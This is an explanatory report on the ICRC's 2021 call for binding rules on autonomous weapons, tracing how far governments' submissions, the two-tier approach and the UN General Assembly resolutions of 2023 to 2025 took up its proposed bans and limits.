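# The ICRC's 2021 Position on Autonomous Weapons and Its Uptake in UN General Assembly Resolutions

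## What did the ICRC recommend in 2021, and why?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, is a neutral humanitarian organisation that protects and assists people affected by war. It also helps prepare new rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and protects civilians, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to keep fighting.

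That law includes treaties on particular weapons. One of them, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2016 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In New York, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, deals with the subject. States vote there on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does.

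The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general pattern such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may not know them.

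The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. It includes landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, which most navies have had for decades, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked. The ICRC's legal paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, draws that boundary explicitly.

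### Two bans and four kinds of limit

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, but it had left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it settled the question. In a position and background paper, the ICRC (2021) declared itself convinced that the limits should be new, legally binding rules, and it set out what they should contain:

1. States should expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. The best means would be a ban on systems whose design or manner of use leaves effects that "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
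2. States should rule out the use of autonomous weapons against human beings, through a ban on systems "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. States should regulate the design and use of all the others by combining four kinds of limit:
   - limits on targets, for example "constraining them to objects that are military objectives by nature";
   - limits on "duration, geographical scope and scale of use", partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
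   - limits on the situation, for example to places "where civilians or civilian objects are not present";
   - requirements for the way people and machine interact, above all "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

A military objective by nature is an object that is military in itself, such as a tank, a warship or a military radar. A hotel that houses troops for a week is a military objective only through its use, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross is one only through its purpose.

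The campaign group Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, welcomed both the call for new law and the structure of the proposed rules, which resembles what states now call the two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch simplified the position in *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021), writing that the ICRC wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. That is broader than the ICRC's text, which would leave a ship's missile defences lawful. The ICRC repeated in June 2026 that it did not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

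### The reasons for each recommendation

Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented the position to diplomats in a speech titled *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He said new rules should clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and supplement that law, especially on ethical grounds. The recommendations are split unevenly between these two purposes.

The ICRC's recommended ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would mostly clarify existing law. Customary law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that if the people responsible for a weapon cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger it, they cannot direct it as the law requires or explain afterwards why it struck a particular person or house.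 Machine learning can make this problem worse by making the weapon's inner process opaque even to its makers. Neither the lawyer who reviews such a weapon before it enters service nor the commander who uses it can then reasonably anticipate what will trigger it. The ICRC later compared such use to blind firing. On this reading, a treaty would mainly help identify which autonomous weapons are already illegal.

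The ICRC makes an ethical and a legal argument for the anti-personnel ban. The ethical argument, which applies to soldiers as much as to civilians, concerns human agency, moral responsibility and dignity. Someone who deliberates before killing recognises the other as a human being and carries responsibility for the choice. That person can also hold back when the law would permit the shot. None of this happens when a sensor match triggers the weapon, and the ICRC calls the result "death by algorithm".

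The legal argument starts from the fact that a person's status depends heavily on context. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, who keeps protection from attack if he plans to sell them but loses it for as long as he is participating in hostilities if he steals them for the enemy. It adds that France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier can change from lawful target to protected person within seconds, long after the commander has launched the weapon.

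Even so, the ICRC does not claim that existing law already forbids every anti-personnel autonomous weapon. It said in 2021, and again in 2025, that it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them would not carry a significant risk of violations. The 2025 paper adds that using such weapons at scale, in swarms that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness, may amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A complete ban would still add to the law, and the case for it relies on ethics.

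The ICRC recommended limits on all other autonomous weapons because the user makes the legal judgement at launch, and circumstances can change before the strike. The enemy may return a requisitioned truck to its owner, or civilians may walk into the area. Maurer asked his audience to imagine a weapon whose sensor mistakes civilian buses for troop transports, so that it starts striking all of them over a wide area with nobody able to intervene. The risk grows with the length of the operation, the size of the area, the number of strikes and how cluttered the surroundings are, and each limit restricts one of these factors. The ICRC based the limits largely on what armed forces already did.

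These limits partly clarify existing law and partly add to it. Attackers already have to verify their targets and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But the law also lets them strike a hotel full of troops, and cause some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A rule that confined autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, would therefore prohibit some attacks that are lawful today. In 2021 the ICRC offered both restrictions as examples, introduced by "such as". Under the 2025 paper, new rules "must" contain both, and a weapon that its user cannot feasibly supervise must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

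### Three weapons under the rules

The ICRC counts loitering munitions that home on military radar among the autonomous weapons already in use. Its definition applies when the munition circles and waits for any transmitter that fits its profile, but not when a pilot picks out one radar and fires a missile at it, because a person has then chosen the target. Neither of the ICRC's proposed bans covers the loitering munition as long as the user understands what will trigger it. The strike may kill the radar's crew, but the anti-personnel ban covers only force that the weapon directs at people, and this weapon selects the radar as its target.

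Under the ICRC's recommended limits, the user would have to restrict the munition's flight time, range and number of strikes, and keep some means of calling it off. The user would also have to check where the radars are, because striking one on the roof of an apartment block would violate the limit on situations of use even though radars are permitted targets.

The 2021 paper lists an armed quadcopter that selects people by facial recognition among the weapons that could become autonomous. The proposed anti-personnel ban would prohibit it whatever its error rate. A better camera would not resolve the legal objection either, because a face match establishes who someone is, but the legality of attacking them also depends on what they are doing and whether they are still able to fight.

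The same aircraft is treated differently if an operator must approve each shot, because it then no longer applies force without human intervention. The ICRC applied this distinction to the "sentry guns" at some borders. They selected human targets by themselves, but as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise fire. It warned that removing this requirement would take only "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine".

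The ban on unpredictable weapons applies to a weapon whose targeting parameters change through learning during use. One example is a weapon that starts with the profile of one type of tank and revises that profile as it meets new vehicles. This is very nearly the ICRC's own example of an opaque system. The ban applies even though the first profile contained only tanks, because states have to review a weapon again when a modification alters how it works, and nobody can do that in the middle of an attack. Learning that only improved the weapon's route would not matter, because the ICRC is concerned with changes that affect the use of force.

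Machine-learning models that engineers freeze before deployment are harder to classify. Under the 2021 wording, the classification depends on whether the user can sufficiently predict the weapon's effects. The 2025 paper's main concern is systems that change after an attack has begun, but its closing list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes, without qualification, those "which incorporate machine learning". Read literally, that would include a large share of modern target recognition.

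### Objections from law and military practice

Within a week, Cox (2021), a former US Army legal adviser, wrote the first published criticism, *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*. He took the lack of consensus in the CCW as a sign that a ban was not warranted. He argued that states go to such talks to preserve the combat effectiveness of their forces, so they can reasonably want a weapon that is more lethal and keeps their own soldiers out of range.

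The host of Lawfire, the Duke University blog that carried the essay, also argued more generally against rules for single technologies, saying that they become outdated quickly and invite endless argument over what they cover. The host added that if a banned weapon turns out to protect civilians better, soldiers will lose respect for the law that bans it. On this view, an autonomous weapon need only comply with the core principles at least as well as a commander could expect of a weapon without autonomy.

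The ICRC's 2025 paper accepts that a rigorous legal review under existing law should already impose many of the limits it proposes. It still argues for new rules because states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so each will review them by its own interpretation, and because the law does not settle the ethical questions. The first reason is the stronger one, and the disagreement is real. An army that interprets "feasible precautions" loosely can, in good conscience, field a weapon that a neighbouring army would reject.

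The ICRC regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and cites their history as evidence that partial restrictions can be inadequate. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996 with fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay live. In 1997, most of them banned anti-personnel mines. The ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines, and the ICRC uses this as a precedent for treating people and objects differently.

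Cox considers the same treaty a failure. It had 164 parties when he wrote, and the later convention on cluster munitions had 110, but neither binds the states that stayed out, and neither has become customary law. Cox judges a ban by the states it binds, while the ICRC points to the number of mine victims, which has fallen greatly since 1997. The ICRC concedes that the reluctance of military powers has kept mines from disappearing.

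The analogy with mines also has a limit that neither dwells on. Mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and states had seen the resulting harm before they acted. A drone with a camera can at least attempt the distinction, so the ICRC has to argue that it is indiscriminate. The ICRC's other precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, fits the timing better because states adopted it before anyone had fielded the weapons. They did so by consensus, through a protocol to the CCW. This helps the ICRC's case for acting early and Cox's case for staying in the CCW, which the 2021 position had in any event offered to support.

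Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security predicted in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* that if states took up the recommendations, the debate would turn to what terms like "unpredictable" meant. The ICRC had itself written that all autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable to some degree, so the scope of the ban depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

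The 2025 paper partly defines that word by requiring that a user be able to predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". To do so, the user must know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how the system may err, malfunction or respond to enemy deception. The ICRC doubts that a commander could meet this standard with complex swarms, whose behaviour engineers can describe only as probabilities.

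This standard sets no numerical threshold, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether a two per cent error rate is acceptable. But the law of war already uses standards of this type. It forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and armies apply both. The vagueness is a weak reason to have no rule, but it does justify drafting one more carefully, particularly on machine learning.

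The most fundamental objection comes from Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argued that critics measure these weapons against an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, because fear, fatigue and bias distort human judgement, most of all in combat. Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do.

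In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers his critics and narrows the claim to a relative test. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He also disputes the argument about surrender. He says the law's categories mostly depend on visible behaviour, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a flag, so recognising surrender is a matter of classification. He grants that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He also asks what the moral objection to unpredictability could be if a machine's unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than people's predictable errors.

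In 2021 the ICRC answered an earlier form of this argument by rejecting the comparison between people and machines. It said that people fight in both cases, so the comparison should be between the results when they use ordinary weapons against targets they choose and the results when they use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. This correction is fair, because a machine does not obey or break the law by itself. But it still compares results, and Heller could accept it. The ICRC asserts that autonomy makes every existing difficulty worse, based on how the weapons work rather than on casualty figures. Heller has laboratory studies and statistics on soldiers' errors, but his claim about how machines will perform is a forecast.

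The ICRC has the stronger evidence on surrender. If governments disagree about what a white flag means, a classifier has no settled category to learn, and a man who is unconscious or writhing in pain gives no signal.

In practice the two positions are closer than their language suggests. Heller expects machines to outperform people soonest in the air and at sea, where most targets are aircraft, missiles and ships. The ICRC would regulate autonomous weapons used against such targets, not ban them. Heller allows that in close fighting in dense cities, machines may take decades to outperform people, or may never do so. The two disagree about whether a weapon that did spare more civilians should still be barred from picking out soldiers by profile. The ICRC's ethical argument is that it should, regardless of test results. Heller finds it ethically troubling to refuse a weapon that would reduce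 suffering.

### From "not yet in use" to the war in Ukraine

The ICRC also based its recommended ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons on existing practice. In 2021 it knew of no such weapons in use other than landmines. The 2025 paper still described the ban as "grounded in present practice" and most effective if states agreed on it before such weapons existed, but that description may already have been out of date.

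In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 to find and attack targets on their own, with no link to an operator. Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The account comes from one man in the industry and describes a single test. The same report says that Ukraine bars its drones from attacking people without human control in the final stage, and that officials were discussing a looser rule. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the test as probably the first time autonomous drones killed people.

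The UN and the ICRC have been more cautious. They had not confirmed any battlefield use when they renewed their joint appeal for a treaty in August 2026, and they warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans, as PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ICRC can no longer present its ban as a codification of what armies already do, and would have to persuade at least one army to stop using such weapons.

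A second incident falls under a different recommendation. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no antenna and a small commercial Nvidia computer on board flew at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia. Its software was trained to recognise propane tanks. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, reports that the drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. The drone was not targeting people, so the anti-personnel ban would not have covered it. But propane tanks at a filling station are not military objectives by nature, and civilians were beside them.

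## How did the recommendations relate to the "two-tier approach" that states adopted?

Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations have this structure, and in 2023 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts accepted a version of it by consensus. But states disagree about what to prohibit, and many that support the two-tier approach leave out the ban the ICRC recommended on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

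### An old structure applied to a new weapon

The two-tier structure is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. The CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions", and its protocol on mines bans some types and restricts others. Pakistan pointed to the existing protocols as a model in its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which collects governments' views.

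The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, applied the two-tier structure to autonomous weapons before the ICRC did. In November 2019 it published elements for a treaty that combined prohibitions with positive obligations. A government that proposes two tiers is therefore not necessarily following the ICRC.

After May 2021, groups of states put forward their own proposals. In July 2022 thirteen delegations, including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol to the CCW. It would have banned autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, including those whose workings nobody can predict or explain. In March 2023 a group led by the United States proposed draft articles. Two months later the thirteen delegations revised their protocol and gave regulations a separate section, with documented borrowings from the American-led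 text.

On 21 October 2022, Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the UN General Assembly's First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The states said that discussions in the CCW had produced convergence on the two-tier approach of prohibiting autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law) and regulating other types. They thanked the ICRC, UN researchers, civil society and the technology community for their contributions to the debate, but did not mention the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

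The United States signed the joint statement, as Kimball (2022) reported in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and so did Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia did not. Gaining such broad support required vague wording. The text calls for "internationally agreed rules and limits" without saying that they should be legally binding, and it lists human "control, judgement and involvement" together because states understand those terms differently. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* explains that the drafters emphasised common ground and left contentious issues unresolved. The campaign group considered the politics around the statement more significant than its wording.

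The 70 states had described the first tier but had not asked for a treaty. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean delegates met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty "with prohibitions and regulations". Their communiqué names the ICRC among those who had repeatedly asked for such a treaty, but it does not specify which weapons the first tier would prohibit. The leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries, including Spain and Portugal, repeated the call a month later.

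The Group of Governmental Experts then included the basic idea in its 2023 report, which concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with international humanitarian law and should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other systems' operations. South Korea and Singapore describe this as agreement on the two-tier approach. The Group works by consensus, so even the parties that oppose new law did not block the report.

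### What belongs in the first tier

In the narrower version, states would prohibit only weapons that existing law rules out. France's list, which is typical, covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects users cannot limit, anticipate or control. France adds systems that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", which it also considers incompatible with the law. Norway accepts that such weapons are already illegal, but wants an explicit ban for clarity.

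This list largely overlaps with the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, which also mostly clarifies existing law. The main difference is that the ICRC would also ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The facial-recognition quadcopter would be illegal in every case under the ICRC's version, but the narrower version would let states keep it, subject to regulation, if they could use it within existing law.

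Definitions can narrow the first tier further. In 2024, France, Germany and five other European states proposed reserving one category for systems that can set their own objectives or change their mission without human validation. Germany uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" only for weapons of that kind. It classifies the Patriot air-defence system as "automatic" even when it fires without human intervention, because its algorithms are deterministic. Under the ICRC's definition, a Patriot in that mode is an autonomous weapon, though one that states would regulate rather than ban. Germany can therefore support a complete prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons, as it defines them, without giving up systems like the Patriot.

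The chair's summary of an April 2024 conference in Vienna, hosted by Austria and attended by 144 states, falls between the two versions. It defined the first tier as weapons that break international law "or that are ethically unacceptable". Twenty states, including Austria, associated themselves with the summary. The ethical criterion could cover the autonomous weapons that the ICRC wants banned because they target people, but it does not commit states to that ban. The summary calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue" without saying what states should do about it.

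The ICRC uses the label "two-tier approach" for its own version. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, describes a "widely supported" two-tier approach and puts weapons that target humans directly in the prohibited tier. The wide support is for the two-tier structure, not necessarily for this ban. The paper also presents these weapons as an "unacceptable risk of violating IHL", whereas in 2021 the ICRC based much of its case on ethics. The new wording brings the ban closer to the narrower version. A state could now support the ban on legal grounds alone if it accepts the ICRC's assessment of the risk, but not if it thinks an army can manage that risk through training and testing.

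### The Secretary-General's version

UN Secretary-General António Guterres adopted the two-tier approach in his *New Agenda for Peace*, a 2023 policy brief on international security. He asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other types. His proposal is close to the narrower version and contains no separate ban on targeting people.

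On 5 October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged world leaders to open negotiations on a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to finish by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ICRC's call for binding law now had the Secretary-General's support and a deadline. Austria, Fiji and Mexico all cited the joint appeal in 2024. Citing it shows support for negotiations, but not necessarily for everything the ICRC wants in a treaty.

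Guterres's own position is closer to the ICRC's than his treaty formula is. In the conclusions to his 2024 report as UN Secretary-General, he repeated the formula but also called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". He wrote that international law should ban machines with the power and discretion to take human lives.

In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted negotiations concluded by 2026. But when they renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, they asked for negotiations to "begin now", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. UN Geneva (2026) read out the appeal at a press briefing, including the warning that "the risks have intensified". They again called for prohibitions and restrictions but, as the Associated Press noted, did not call for a blanket ban.

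### What governments told the Secretary-General

The 2024 report gives the best comparison of national positions because governments were all answering the same General Assembly request from December 2023. In its March 2024 submission, *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC told the Secretary-General that "a new legally binding instrument is needed".

The ICRC had by then turned its 2021 recommendations into draft treaty clauses, which Kiribati reproduced in its own submission. The clauses would prohibit states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring the weapons as well as using them. Under the clause on unpredictability, a user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, above all what will trigger it, and to predict and limit its effects as the law requires. The anti-personnel clause covers any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact"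 of a person, a phrase from the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also covers any system whose target profile represents people in some other way.

Eight submissions show the range of views:

| State | What it would prohibit | Force against people | New binding law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiribati | Unpredictable weapons, in the ICRC's draft wording | Banned | Yes |
| Fiji | Weapons without meaningful human control | Banned | Yes |
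| Austria | Weapons with effects that users cannot adequately explain, predict or control | Banned where it violates human dignity and the principles of humanity or public conscience | Yes |
| Ireland | Weapons that cannot comply with the law or are not predictable, controllable or understandable enough | No separate ban | Yes |
| Pakistan | Weapons that act without human control and that users cannot understand, predict and explain | No separate ban, but only objects may be targets | Yes |
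| Norway | Weapons that existing law already rules out | A question for states to address | Yes, for the prohibitions |
| China | "Unacceptable" weapons, which it identifies by five characteristics | No separate ban | Yes, for "unacceptable" weapons |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | No ban | No |

Austria, Fiji, Ireland, Kiribati and Norway had all signed the 2022 joint statement, but only Fiji and Kiribati wanted an unqualified ban on targeting people. The scope of Austria's ban depends on which systems violate human dignity. If every machine that selects a person as a target does so, as the ICRC argues, Austria's ban is as broad as the ICRC's. A government that rejects this argument could accept Austria's wording and still keep some anti-personnel systems.

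Pakistan's proposal has much the same effect, although none of its first-tier bans mentions people. It would restrict all permitted autonomous weapons to "objects that are military objectives by nature". A soldier is not an object, so the quadcopter would break this second-tier rule. The ICRC's own limit on targets has the same effect, so a treaty that kept it could still protect people from being targets even if negotiators dropped the anti-personnel ban. The protection would be weaker, because Pakistan's bans cover development, production and transfer, while the restriction on targets covers how states use permitted weapons.

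China also supports a tiered approach. It wants a treaty prohibiting "unacceptable" systems, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, and proposes measures to reduce risk for "acceptable" ones. It insists that states first agree on a definition, which would determine how much China would give up. It opposes blanket bans, which it sees as a threat to legitimate defence.

Russia rejects sorting autonomous weapons into tiers, arguing that states should avoid calling them "good" or "bad", and it sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Yet its own list of ways to keep control over such weapons is close to the ICRC's limits. The list includes limiting their targets, operating time, area and scale of use, and being able to intervene and switch them off. Russia disagrees about who should decide, and wants to leave the specific forms and methods of control to each state.

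Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and it objects to the basis for a ban on unpredictable weapons. It says that predictability, reliability and human control can help an army apply humanitarian law but are not themselves rules of that law, and that using them to frame prohibitions would cause legal and practical problems. The ICRC answers that a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will strike cannot apply the rules that Israel does accept. This reply is strong for a weapon whose triggers nobody understands, but weaker for one that is only somewhat unreliable, since armies already use weapons that sometimes miss.

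The report's summary says that "many" states supported the two-tier approach, defined in the narrower way, and that "several" called for a ban on systems designed to target humans directly. It gives no totals and defines neither word, but the contrast suggests that this ban had less support.

Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) found that 58 of the 91 replies came from states, groups of states or international organisations. According to Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, the campaign classed 47 of these as supporting some form of prohibition or regulation. These figures count submissions, some of them joint, so 47 out of 58 is not a share of the world's governments. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the 58 submissions represented more than 73 countries.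 The category of supporters is broad enough to include both Kiribati and Norway. The count shows support for having rules, but it is little guide to support for the ICRC's own prohibitions.

### How to recognise the ICRC's influence

Agreement with the ICRC is weak evidence of its influence, because governments that start from the same law and military practice may reach the same conclusions on their own. A citation is better evidence if it is for the proposal in question. Distinctive wording copied from the ICRC also counts. The most convincing evidence would be a government that opposed a rule before May 2021, supported it afterwards and gave the ICRC's arguments as a reason.

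By these standards, Kiribati is the clearest case of uptake. It quotes the ICRC's draft clauses at length and "strongly endorses" them. But it says its call for a treaty is based on regional declarations from West Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, so the ICRC's influence is easiest to see in the details of Kiribati's proposal.

Ireland cites the ICRC selectively. It adopts the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and credits the ICRC, among others, for several of its ethical points, but its list of prohibitions does not include a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Fiji supports that ban and quotes the 2023 joint appeal, but it also wants a ban on weapons without "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch and other campaigners use that phrase, whereas the ICRC's 2021 recommendations refer to unpredictability, so Fiji may have taken its two prohibitions from the campaigners.

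Pakistan does not mention the ICRC, but its wording is close to the ICRC's 2021 position. It includes the restriction to military objectives by nature, which is distinctive because it is much tighter than existing law. It also includes limits on "duration, geographical scope and scale" and a requirement that users be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. The ICRC's position contained all of these, so Pakistan probably borrowed the combination from it, though it could have taken it from another document in the Geneva talks.

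The phrase about duration, area and scale is weak evidence of the ICRC's influence by itself. By 2024 it had appeared in the thirteen delegations' draft protocol and the Group's consensus report, and governments as far apart as Japan and Norway were using it. The ICRC's limits also followed existing military practice, so some convergence was likely.

None of the eight governments says that the ICRC persuaded it to change its position. The Netherlands comes closer to documenting the sources of its position. Its June 2022 policy refers to a report by two Dutch advisory bodies, and cites a 2020 study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for the principle that controls should depend on the weapon, its surroundings and its user. This is good evidence that the ICRC's earlier research reached the Dutch government. The Dutch proposals still follow the narrower version,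 which would ban weapons designed to attack civilians but not weapons designed to attack soldiers.

Some influence happens in private meetings and leaves little public trace. At a workshop in February 2022, one national Red Cross or Red Crescent society said that its dialogue with its government would not have been possible without the ICRC's position. The account comes from the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), for which an ICRC adviser served as rapporteur, and it names neither the society nor the government. It is evidence that the position made dialogue possible, but it does not show whether the government then changed its policy.

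The ICRC's own movement adopted its formula most fully. *Weapons and international humanitarian law*, an October 2024 resolution of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, calls on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those "designed or used to target humans", and to restrict all others. The ICRC prepared the text in consultation with the other parts of the movement. Their support gives the ICRC allies in many countries but does not commit any government.

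## What did the General Assembly resolutions take up, and what did they leave out?

The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its First Committee backed a fourth text in October 2026. The three adopted resolutions thank the ICRC, along with many others, for its contributions to the debate. The second and third also note that the UN Secretary-General wants a two-tier treaty. None of them contains either of the bans the ICRC recommended in 2021.

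Austria leads the group of states behind the resolutions. More than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW, whose parties decide by consensus. In the General Assembly, every member has a vote and no single state can block a text. The ICRC is an observer there, so it can speak but not vote. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of its legal division, delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October.

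### How the wording changed

A UN resolution opens with a preamble, which gives background and general views. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, with the requests and decisions. The three adopted resolutions compare as follows:

| | 78/241 (2023) | 79/62 (2024) | 80/57 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Thanks it among others and invites its views | Thanks it among others | Thanks it among others |
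| Two tiers | No mention | Notes the Secretary-General's calls | Notes the Secretary-General's calls |
| Binding instrument | No mention | Notes his calls to conclude negotiations urgently | Notes his calls to commence negotiations |
| Human control | Lists the "role of humans" as a topic for states' views | Refers to the "role of humans" | Stresses the importance of the "role of humans" |
| Next step | Secretary-General to collect views and report | Consultations in New York, open to all states | CCW parties to work towards completing the Geneva elements |

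Resolution 78/241 is the most cautious of the three. It stresses an "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. It acknowledges the February 2023 conference in Costa Rica but leaves out the conference's call for a treaty. It also recognises the Secretary-General's efforts under his New Agenda for Peace without mentioning that he had asked for a treaty by 2026.

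The two-tier approach entered the text in 2024, in a preambular paragraph noting António Guterres's calls for a legally binding instrument. The Assembly decided in 2001 that "notes" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so states that voted for this paragraph acknowledged his calls without endorsing them.

The paragraph credits only Guterres, not the ICRC. His version of the first tier is narrower than the ICRC's, so even a state that fully endorsed his calls would not be endorsing everything the ICRC proposed for that tier.

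Resolution 80/57 changed the call to conclude negotiations urgently into a call to commence them. This was more realistic, since nobody had yet opened negotiations, but it dropped the urgency. The resolution also added Guterres's remark that the work in the CCW "is moving in the right direction", which suits governments that want to keep the subject in Geneva.

The 2024 and 2025 resolutions come closest to a prohibition when they say that weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law "must not be used". This restates existing law, and the 2025 text introduces it with "Reaffirming". Unlike the ICRC's draft clauses, the statement covers only use, and it leaves each state to judge which weapons cannot comply. A government could vote for all three resolutions and keep building a facial-recognition quadcopter if it believed it could use the weapon lawfully in some battles.

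The phrase "role of humans" is similarly undemanding, since an engineer who wrote a target profile months before an attack has played a role in it. The resolutions do not require the supervision during an attack that the ICRC recommended, or any of the other limits it proposed.

The resolutions' wording on scope, though, is close to the ICRC's. Their titles refer to "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, but their main provisions mostly drop that word, and the ICRC's definition does not depend on lethality either. Iran cited this wider scope, along with the lack of a clear definition, as a reason for abstaining in 2025.

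### What the votes measure

The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order:

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) |
| 79/62 | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) |
| 80/57 | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) |

In all six votes, between 90 and 93 per cent of the delegations taking part were in favour. The number of votes in favour in the committee fell each year, but fewer delegations took part in 2025, when 169 recorded a position, compared with 177 in each of the two previous years.

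Attendance also explains much of the difference between the committee and full Assembly votes. In 2024, votes in favour rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly after Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

Votes on single paragraphs are more informative. Any state can request one, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists eleven for that year's text. The results for the paragraph on the two-tier approach were:

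- **2024:** 135–2–19 in the committee and 138–1–20 in the full Assembly.
- **2025:** 135–3–14 in the committee and 140–3–14 in the full Assembly.

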